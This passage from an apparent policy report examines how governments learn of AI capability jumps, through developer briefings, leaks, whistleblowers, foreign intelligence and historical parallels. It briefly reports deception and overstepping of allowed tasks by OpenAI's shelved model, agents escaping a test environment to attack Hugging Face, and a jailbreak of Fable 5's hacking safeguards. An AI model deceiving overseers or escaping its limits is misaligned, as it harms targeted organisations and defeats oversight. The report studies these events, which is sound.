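Anthropic was warning the government about Mythos while suing part of it. The Pentagon had wanted a contract allowing any lawful use of the company's models, but Anthropic had insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", and President Trump told all agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic filed its lawsuits in March. One court blocked the government-wide ban that month, and in April an appeals court declined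 to suspend the Pentagon's designation for the time being.

The quarrel doesn't seem to have kept the government from learning about the model. Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access* cites a company official who said Anthropic briefed senior officials on the model's offensive and defensive uses before the limited release. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that co-founder Jack Clark said publicly that "the government has to know about this stuff". But the quarrel made some officials wary of acting on what they heard. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) called the topic a "hot potato" inside the administration.

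A briefing didn't guarantee access to the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on CISA's lack of access reported on 21 April that the NSA was using Mythos, even though the NSA is part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic. CAISI was reportedly testing it too. CISA, which advises power companies and banks on attacks, had been briefed but didn't have the model. It had lost more than a third of its staff, but Axios couldn't establish whether that was why it had been slow to get access. The Treasury was still negotiating for access in mid-April, after its secretary had urged the banks to use Mythos to find their weak points.

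Agencies further from national security waited longer even for a briefing. Anthropic briefed the chief information officers who run federal departments' computer systems on 7 and 8 May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). That was a month after the announcement and more than ten weeks after the first internal use.

Members of a group on the chat service Discord told Bloomberg that they had used Mythos without an invitation since 7 April, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026). Their use began about nine weeks before CISA got full access.

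Allies also got unequal access. British security agencies said they had the model through AISI, according to The American Bazaar, while the EU's cybersecurity agency waited until September. Anthropic chose its first partners in consultation with American officials, not under any set rule, and others had to ask for access.

The briefings were also useful to Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* on Amodei's White House visit quotes a US official who complained that the company was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government". It is fair to suspect this of any firm in a lawsuit with its regulator or customer. AISI's tests did confirm the jump in hacking ability that Anthropic had warned about. But an official who gets such a briefing has to judge how much of it is salesmanship, and in April the agencies without the model had no way to check.

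### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Personal contacts can also carry news that the developer doesn't want to send. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public with safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found what they considered a jailbreak, meaning a way to get a model past its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) together give the sequence:

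| Time (Washington) | Event |
|---|---|
| By 11 June | Amazon tells Anthropic about the jailbreak |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions it on a White House call about something else, then speaks to Bessent |
| 11 June, evening, to 12 June, morning | At least five other companies call senior officials |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
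| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | A Commerce Department letter bars all foreign nationals from using either model |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic takes both models offline for everyone, because it can't check its users' nationality |

Barely a day passed between Jassy's remark and the letter. No statutory channel described so far comes close to that speed.

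People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy raised the matter almost in passing and that White House officials referred him to Bessent, but Axios describes an urgent report and a round of calls. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so its people had reason to play down its role. The investment also makes the warning more credible, because Amazon stood to lose money if officials overreacted. Axios doesn't name the other five companies, so it is unclear whether any of them compete with Anthropic.

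The call warned officials that ordinary customers might be able to use abilities the safeguards were meant to block. It did not reveal a capability jump, because officials had known for two months what this class of model could do. Whether customers could in fact get past the safeguards is still disputed. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the opposing view of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

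Evaluators could have settled much of this by giving GPT-5.5 the same code and request and comparing the answers. A day is short for such work but probably enough for one task on two models. Herrera and Nolan don't mention any such check before the letter went out, and neither does Axios. The letter gave no details, and Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence. Rozenshtein explains that export law probably let Commerce impose the restriction at once without consulting the public.

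Anthropic and the administration also disagree about what they told each other before the release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told officials the release date several times and that nobody objected. Anthropic says it had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), while administration officials say it failed to honour the June executive order on early access to models. A dated formal filing would have made this dispute much quicker to resolve.

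Officials were already inclined to distrust Anthropic. Weeks earlier, they had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic says it cut the firm off quickly when asked. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the episode damaged trust and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

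Anthropic also tried to resolve the dispute through personal contacts. It sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. In later negotiations, co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026). The White House dropped the restrictions at the end of June. One of Axios' sources thought the dispute might depend on the company's attitude, since no model can resist every jailbreak.

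If a company's standing affects how officials read the evidence, they may overreact to a firm they distrust and underreact to one they like. An administration official told Axios that no other model was a national security threat because none had passed the bar Mythos set. But if Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, officials held one developer to a stricter standard than another for the same behaviour.

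The episode may also make companies less willing to report such problems to governments. Amazon employees joked that their firm had "snitched". The next company to find a hole in a partner's safeguards may tell only the partner, because it has seen how one phone call led to a product being taken down that many people, including its own engineers, used.

### The encryption findings of December 2026

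Anthropic and OpenAI had far less trouble when they privately told the US government about the weaknesses they had found in the mathematics of encryption. The NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director told the public on 2 December.

The NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics. Eight technology companies endorsed that advice the same day. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, followed on 3 December with a short statement that named no algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI described their role on 5 December.

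The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that week that the US had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. A government that the US didn't brief had only the public statements, and it couldn't learn from them which of its own systems to fix first.

The case for secrecy is much stronger here than it was in June. Anyone who learned the method could start attacking long before most organisations had replaced their encryption. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A private briefing let a few people with the right skills examine the mathematics while the companies restricted access to it. A report to a state emergency office would have shared the secret with more people, few of whom could have judged it.

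But the secret began to leak within two days, partly because the NSA could not give useful advice without giving hints. Its guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, without saying that anyone had broken them. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes what followed. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the list that the target might be a common type of elliptic-curve encryption. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him much the same. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had attended a briefing and advised people to assume that the two main kinds of web encryption were affected. Most academic cryptographers stayed silent. As Soghoian understands it, those who knew the details had promised secrecy and would lose access to the information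 if they talked.

Soghoian also points out that the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could use a flaw that nobody else knows about. He asks whether the agency already knew of these weaknesses and kept quiet, which only people with access to classified information can answer. A company that reports a flaw to the NSA alone is trusting it to put defence first. In this case the agency did urge a fast replacement, but it would have had trouble doing otherwise, because two rival companies knew of the problem and other researchers were likely to find it.

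The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this without the discovery dates. The companies have a reasonable motive for withholding the dates, which might help a rival work out which model found the weaknesses and how long it took.

In June, Trump signed an order giving agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. By December, the NSA wanted owners of classified networks to speed up immediately. Officials who had known of the weaknesses in June would probably have set earlier deadlines, so they most likely learned of them in the second half of the year. This is weak evidence, since the June dates may only reflect how fast agencies can replace their equipment, or a wish to keep the weaknesses secret.

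### Subjects a company may not raise

A developer has the most reason to contact the US government when a model's new capabilities involve hacking or encryption. The developer can't repair the world's software by itself, but a government can summon bank chiefs or tell military contractors to change their equipment. The company will also want to have warned officials in case attackers later use a similar model.

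A sudden advance in automated AI research is different because it gives officials no flaw to patch, so the company gains little practical help by telling them. The news might also reach competitors or lead to restrictions, and after June 2026 no developer can dismiss the possibility of restrictions. A company might still report such an advance out of conscience or to keep its good name with officials. But if it said nothing, the government could not tell from its silence whether an advance had occurred.

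Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan in April that he was struck by society's reliance on the judgement of "a handful of private actors" about who should get Mythos. His point applies equally to decisions about who hears about the next model and when.

### Employees who go around management

An employee can tell the government what a company has not disclosed, and California's SB 53 protects some employees who do. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal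 reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and pass the reports to their directors at least quarterly.

Suppose an evaluator at Halden, the invented company from earlier, sees the test results on 22 March and thinks management is stalling. She could write to CAISI, a federal body, the next day. That would cut the time between T1 and T2 from 18 days to one.

But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Halden's evaluator probably qualifies, but an engineer who notices a strange jump in a training chart may not. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but a capability jump isn't one. Someone who sees only that a score has doubled might also struggle to show a "specific and substantial" danger. And SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who takes the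 story to a newspaper.

The EU's whistleblower directive, which also covers breaches of the AI Act, protects a wider group of people, including contractors and former staff. Authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for instance when the person reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest. It is less useful for early warning because it concerns breaches of the law. An employee could report that a company had failed to notify the Commission of a large training run, but not that a properly notified model had become much better at hacking. The directive also works through the national laws of EU countries, so it probably offers little to an employee in San Francisco, where much of the relevant knowledge is.

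### What the newspapers find out

Reporters sometimes learn about models that developers never release. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the newspaper, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was allowed to do.

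None of the reporting duties in California or the EU would have required OpenAI to announce this to the public. Government tests are usually arranged around a release date, and the shelved model no longer had one. Officials in most countries could therefore learn about the model only from the press. The article gave them a reason to call OpenAI but no test data, and it was more about the model's behaviour than its capabilities.

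A leak's one advantage over a briefing is that nobody chooses the audience. On 26 March, twelve days before Anthropic's announcement, a civil servant in Brussels or Canberra could read the same description of Mythos as one in Washington. Hostile governments could read it too, and may have seen it first, because the draft was in a searchable public store before Fortune's reporter alerted Anthropic.

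## Watching AI progress abroad

Officials can ask a developer in their own country for information, even if they can't compel it to answer. No law requires DeepSeek to share information with the US government, or OpenAI with the Chinese government. A government following a foreign developer has to rely on photographs, material it can download, intercepted communications and information from its own companies.

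| Signal | What it reveals about capability | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | How large a model someone could train | Months before training; for smuggled chips, often long afterwards |
| Data-centre construction and power | The same, for one site | Often a year or more before training |
| Hiring | Which subjects a company is working on | Months or years ahead, but vaguely |
| Copying of domestic models | Which skills a developer wants | Sometimes during training |
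| Intercepted communications | Anything staff discuss, including test results | Possibly within days of T1 |
| Human sources | The same, with explanations | Days to months after T1 |
| Papers | Methods, and the developer's own scores | Usually at release or later |
| Open weights | Whatever testers can get the model to do | Days or weeks after release |

### Chips and buildings

Officials can see from American export licences how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies may buy legally, but they tend to learn about smuggled chips late. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Any that reached China could have been running for more than six months by then.

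Smuggling matters less for comparing whole industries. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the fast memory that AI chips need, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. But an analyst worried about a capability jump needs to know whether one company has 50,000 uncounted chips, which an industry-wide estimate can't show.

Data centres are harder to hide. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from satellite images and public documents. They assessed the cooling units on each building, because the power used by the chips turns into heat that the building must remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Similar buildings to the north had so few cooling towers that they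 probably didn't hold powerful AI chips. Coloured smears in the images showed that some fans were turning, and three of the four buildings seemed to be in use.

Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside, assuming a four-month lag between sale and use. They estimated that there were about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

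Their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 operations per second, as in the earlier cluster example, and the whole site trains one model, the training run would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 36 days on the central estimate, 20 days at the top of the range and 80 at the bottom. An analyst could be confident that the site can train such a model, but could not tell whether it could train four a year or seventeen.

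Construction of the site itself gave observers plenty of notice. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the first land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025, 20 months later. Some sites are built faster. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026), in *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, describe another campus whose first 120 megawatts took less than a year to build, though satellites can pass over a site many times even in a year.

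It is much harder to infer developers' skill from their chips. A site like Horinger has enough computing power to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models, but photographs of its cooling towers can't show whether Huawei or its customers know how to make models that good. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* similarly argues that the US government cannot know how China is using its chips without better information on customers.

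Estimates for China as a whole are rougher still. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published figures for the country's data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. The largest tenant files no accounts with American regulators, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese. The paper's building-by-building count came to more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 for the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* maps 86 sites worldwide, which hold about 44% of the world's AI computing.

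China also publishes its own figures. People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) put Inner Mongolia's computing capacity at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, nearly four times its level less than two years earlier. Such totals are hard to interpret without knowing the numerical precision, because many chips do twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit.

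### People, intercepts and copied models

A company's papers name its researchers, so outsiders can see whom it has hired. In April 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China. That suggests the company didn't depend on foreign training and that fewer people abroad know its staff well enough to hear gossip.

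Intercepted messages and human sources are the only signals in the table that could reveal an unreleased model's test results. Little about such work is public, but a leak gives some idea of what a well-placed source can add. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* analyses a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke in detail about the company's computing resources and Huawei's AI systems. Tech Buzz China's analysts still had to check his claims against technical papers and supply-chain data, since a founder may exaggerate or be wrong about someone else's hardware. Intelligence agencies also have to check their sources' claims, and they restrict who sees the result to protect the source, which can lengthen the step from T2 to T3.

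Domestic developers sometimes see foreign activity before their government does. A company that distils an American model has to send it huge numbers of questions, and the American company can see what those questions are about. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had caught the Chinese developer MiniMax doing this before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic could therefore tell which skills MiniMax wanted, but not how well the new model had learned them.

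Foreign spies also use American models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against roughly thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the group had Anthropic's coding agent do an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The group's use of an American model was weak evidence that it had no Chinese model as good, because it might equally have wanted to hide a Chinese model's abilities or its own identity.

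### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's R1 is the usual example of a foreign model that took the United States by surprise. It reasoned at length before answering, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests, and anyone could download it. But much of the evidence had been public for weeks before the shock:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1 |
| Autumn 2024 | Microsoft sees people it suspects of links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service |
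| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek releases a preview of its own reasoning model |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek publishes V3, the base model for R1, with a technical paper |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; Donald Trump takes office |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares fall 17%, a loss of nearly $600 billion; Trump calls R1 a wake-up call for American industry |
| 28 January 2025 | The White House says the National Security Council is looking into the security implications |

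A failure to collect information explains little of this, because public sources were enough to show that a Chinese company was close behind OpenAI. Officials could have tried the preview online in November, 69 days after OpenAI released its own, and read the V3 paper over the holidays. The government may not have known at the time about Microsoft's observation, which Bloomberg reported only in late January. Outsiders also didn't know how many chips DeepSeek had beyond the 2,048 it described using for V3. Officials needed neither piece of information to see how close DeepSeek was.

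Compute reports would not have helped governments spot DeepSeek-V3, because its training run fell below the reporting thresholds. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Using the standard estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 3% of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's executive order.

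Observers were worse at interpreting the evidence. The V3 paper gave a training cost of about $5.6 million, and many people took this as the full price of a frontier model, although the paper says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The market reacted on 27 January, a week after R1's release. The model had not changed in that time, but DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart.

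It is harder to tell whether anyone failed to brief the country's leaders, because the intelligence agencies haven't published what they told them about DeepSeek that winter. Trump's remark doesn't settle the question, since he might have said the same after reading a warning. R1 did come out at a bad time, on the day one administration replaced another. In October 2024 Biden had signed a memorandum giving officials 90 days to review whether the country's intelligence priorities covered foreign threats to American AI, and that deadline fell on 22 January. In March 2025 the agencies judged in their annual threat assessment that China aimed to overtake the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. That judgement about strategy would have been little use to anyone trying to anticipate a particular model.

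Specialists often say they saw R1 coming. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote at the end of January that V3 was the real innovation and should have caught people's attention a month earlier. He thought its cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. Amodei was writing after R1's release, as a competitor who wanted tighter export controls, but others had said similar things before it. In December, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, publicly praised V3 for reaching frontier quality on a tiny budget.

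The specialists seem right about V3, and the November preview made a model like R1 likely. R1 came as a surprise mostly because people outside the field failed to see what these earlier releases meant. A jump abroad can therefore surprise markets, and perhaps leaders, even when the developer publishes the weights and explains the method. Officials with a specialist to consult in December could have had a month's warning.

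Developers advised the government later, and their advice also served their own interests. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* reports that, in submissions for the administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", while Anthropic focused on the fact that R1 would answer questions about biological weapons. Google's submission didn't mention DeepSeek. An official who read all three would have struggled to tell whether R1 was mainly a commercial, biological or political problem.

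### American tests of Chinese models

In its July 2025 Action Plan, the White House directed intelligence agencies to work with CAISI and others to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. It also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results, as CAISI noted in its first report on DeepSeek. The public can read CAISI's results but can't see how well the intelligence agencies have done.

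The early ones were reassuring for Washington. DeepSeek's models trailed the best American ones, and CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The results from 2026 are closer:

| Model | CAISI published | Overall level | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Like GPT-5, released about 8 months earlier | 32% on a set of hard challenges, against 71% for GPT-5.5 |
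| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 17 July 2026 | Like GPT-5.2, released 6 months earlier | Like Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 23 July 2026 | Not tested | 32% on ExploitBench; 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models |

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI (2026) got a different answer because it chose its tests in advance and included some that weren't public. V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 on mathematics, but on a private programming test it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. An official who read only DeepSeek's paper would have greatly underestimated the gap. The eight-month average also combines very different results, and a government worried about hacking should care more about the hacking score than about school mathematics competitions.

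CAISI's scores may still understate what the models can do, because CAISI gave every model the same simple agent software and limited how much text each could process. As with ARC-AGI-3, an attacker with better software might get much more out of V4 Pro. CAISI did reproduce one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly.

Tests of foreign models have become fast. CAISI (2026) took 22 days from GLM-5.2's release to finish assessing it, and published a summary nine days later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after that model's release and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. K3 didn't run its own code on a target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. But it completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts,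 about three months after Mythos first did. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at writing attacks. This is plausible, because the American models on public sale refuse many requests to write attacks, and a model trained on their outputs can't learn how from refusals.

All these tests start after a Chinese company offers its model to the public, so they can't reveal an unreleased one. They also depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models' weights. If Moonshot kept its next model private, or sold it only inside China, CAISI would have much less to test and the intelligence agencies would have to gather the missing information.

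### The incident channel

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Both governments confirmed this, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

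Neither statement defines an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would carry direct alerts about serious incidents, and that the two countries expected to exchange good practice on testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was still no public word on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent described an agreement on keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed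 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), which is a different subject from telling each other what new models can do.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese company instead. Beijing might have suspected American spies, and Washington could have used the channel to explain that a test had gone wrong. But OpenAI didn't realise its models were responsible until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, so Washington couldn't have given that explanation any earlier.

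Beijing would also have learned from a truthful explanation that an unreleased American model could escape its test environment and attack a well-run company. A frank alert from either government would reveal something about that government's capabilities, so the sender has a reason to be vague. Neither government has a reason to call if a capability jump causes no incident.

### Countries without a frontier developer

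Most governments have no frontier AI developer in their own country. Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". Dependent states can read papers, download open models and buy access to closed ones, but they can suddenly lose access to the closed models, as allied governments did when Anthropic withdrew its two best models in June 2026.

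Testing publicly available models can also give a government an outdated picture of AI progress. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 30 March 2026 that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, for about £65 an attempt, though none had finished. Eight days later Anthropic announced Mythos, which its staff had been using since February and which could finish an attack of this kind. The British report was correct about public models, and the agency's staff may have known more than they published. But a small country that relied on the report would have planned its defences against weaker models than Anthropic already had.

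Allies can share what they know. On 22 June the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier AI would transform hacking within months, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026). Canada, Australia and New Zealand had presumably seen more in private, as Britain did with the cryptography findings in December. For other governments, the warning came eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement and named no company.

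Few governments have built their own channels. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led World Internet Conference report with a Cambridge co-lead, looked at 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. It used only public information, so it may have missed confidential systems. But even a good reporting system would be of limited use in a country whose companies don't build the models.

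### What Beijing knows about its own companies

Since August 2023, Chinese developers have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials therefore hear about most important models before Chinese customers do. But the assessment largely covers a model's output, especially on politics, and a model could pass it easily while being far better at hacking than any earlier model. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so internal deployment is as much of a gap in China as in California.

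Another Chinese rule might indirectly reveal a jump in hacking ability. Since September 2021, companies have had to tell the industry ministry within two days about security flaws they find in their own products. If a developer used a new model to search its software and found hundreds of flaws, the ministry would see a sudden rise in reports, though it would still have to work out the cause.

Beijing also has informal contacts that Washington would struggle to match, through Communist Party branches inside companies, state investors and meetings with founders. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. That suggests senior officials had noticed the company a week before American investors did. But Li had invited people from many fields, and Liang's attendance doesn't show that officials understood what R1 could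 do.

Chinese companies may have reasons to mislead their own government too. A developer that wants state money or chips can gain by overstating its progress, and one that fears restrictions can gain by understating it. Outsiders don't know whether Chinese officials run their own capability tests on unreleased models, but those officials can at least read the results CAISI publishes. In May 2026, for example, they could check DeepSeek's claims against CAISI's evaluation on a US government website.

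## How states detected earlier technological surprises

American intelligence agencies' reports to the president about DeepSeek-R1 are still secret, but governments have declassified much of what they knew about older surprises. In each of the five cases below, a state learned of a breakthrough from a physical trace, a gap in the scientific journals, an open statement, a human source, or a combination of these.

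| Development | What the detecting state expected | What gave it away | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic test, 1949 | A test in mid-1953, most probably | Radioactive dust in the air | 5 days to the first trace, 25 to the announcement |
| British and American bomb projects, from 1941 | No bomb in the foreseeable future | Missing papers and a stolen report | Almost a year from the report's arrival to Stalin's order |
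| Sputnik, 1957 | A satellite by the end of 1957 | Soviet announcements | None, since the forecast came first |
| Indian nuclear tests, 1998 | No test soon | The tests themselves | No warning beforehand |
| Soviet biological weapons, from the 1970s | A much smaller programme | Defectors | About 15 years |

### Dust from the first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. On 3 September an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters to catch radioactive dust, and technicians found traces on them. According to Burr (2009), this was the 112th alert from the American detection system, and earthquakes and other natural events had caused the first 111.

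At first nobody could be sure that the 112th alert was different from the earlier ones. CIA's *Report of Surveilance*, dated 9 September 1949, listed an atomic explosion in Asia as one possible cause, along with volcanoes and gases drifting from an American plutonium plant. Planes then collected more dust, and the Navy tested rainwater from Alaska and Washington. Britain sent up special flights after an American tip, since its next routine flight wasn't due until 14 September. The laboratories worked out that the bomb had used plutonium and had exploded in the last days of August. President Harry Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. Stalin was probably stunned, because he didn't know that the Americans could detect a test.

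The CIA had forecast the Soviet bomb much less well than the filters detected it. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the agency's estimates from October 1946, when it expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest. It repeated that estimate five days before the test. It did so again on 20 September, Burr notes, three days before Truman's announcement, because the analysts who wrote the forecasts had so little contact with the scientists examining the dust.

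The mistake began with the analysts' estimate of Soviet uranium supplies. They thought, based on pre-war geological surveys, that the Soviet Union had too little good ore, and they expected export controls to keep out the equipment it needed. Soviet engineers made do with ore that was often only 1 or 2% uranium. The analysts had evidence of Soviet uranium production from a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany. The plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the whole of the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. So much pure calcium had no use except in refining uranium, and it was enough to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts trusted the surveys instead and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly.

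People began arguing almost at once about how bad the failure was. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress in October that the estimate was wrong by only a few months. That is roughly true of mid-1950, which his agency had called "remotely possible", but the date it considered most probable was off by almost four years. His head of scientific intelligence, Willard Machle, wrote of an "almost total failure" and blamed the analysis rather than the collection of evidence. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked on the problem at the time, blamed hubris. Steury suspects inattention as well, because the office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 and devoted none of them to the Soviet bomb.

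Machle's verdict seems the fairest, but it leaves out the detection system, which worked. Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, had ordered the system in September 1947, and an interim version was running routinely only by the spring of 1949. A government that believed its own forecast could easily have waited another year or two, and would then have had no planes sampling the air for radioactive dust in September 1949.

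### Missing papers and a stolen report

A few years earlier, the Soviet Union had been the one trying to detect a foreign bomb programme. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet experts had assumed nobody could build a bomb in the foreseeable future. Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves, came to disagree. He noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new work on nuclear physics and inferred that the research had become secret. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

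Flyorov was right, but he wrote his letter some 16 months after the papers disappeared. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) dates the disappearance to the end of 1940. Flyorov also couldn't tell from a gap in the journals whether a bomb was feasible, how much uranium it would take or how soon it might be ready.

In July 1941 a British committee known as MAUD reported that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb, and that the work might take two or three years. The historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that a Soviet agent got the report to Moscow by October 1941, but the Soviet government did not act on it. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, thought the agent's material was suspiciously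 good and feared a trap.

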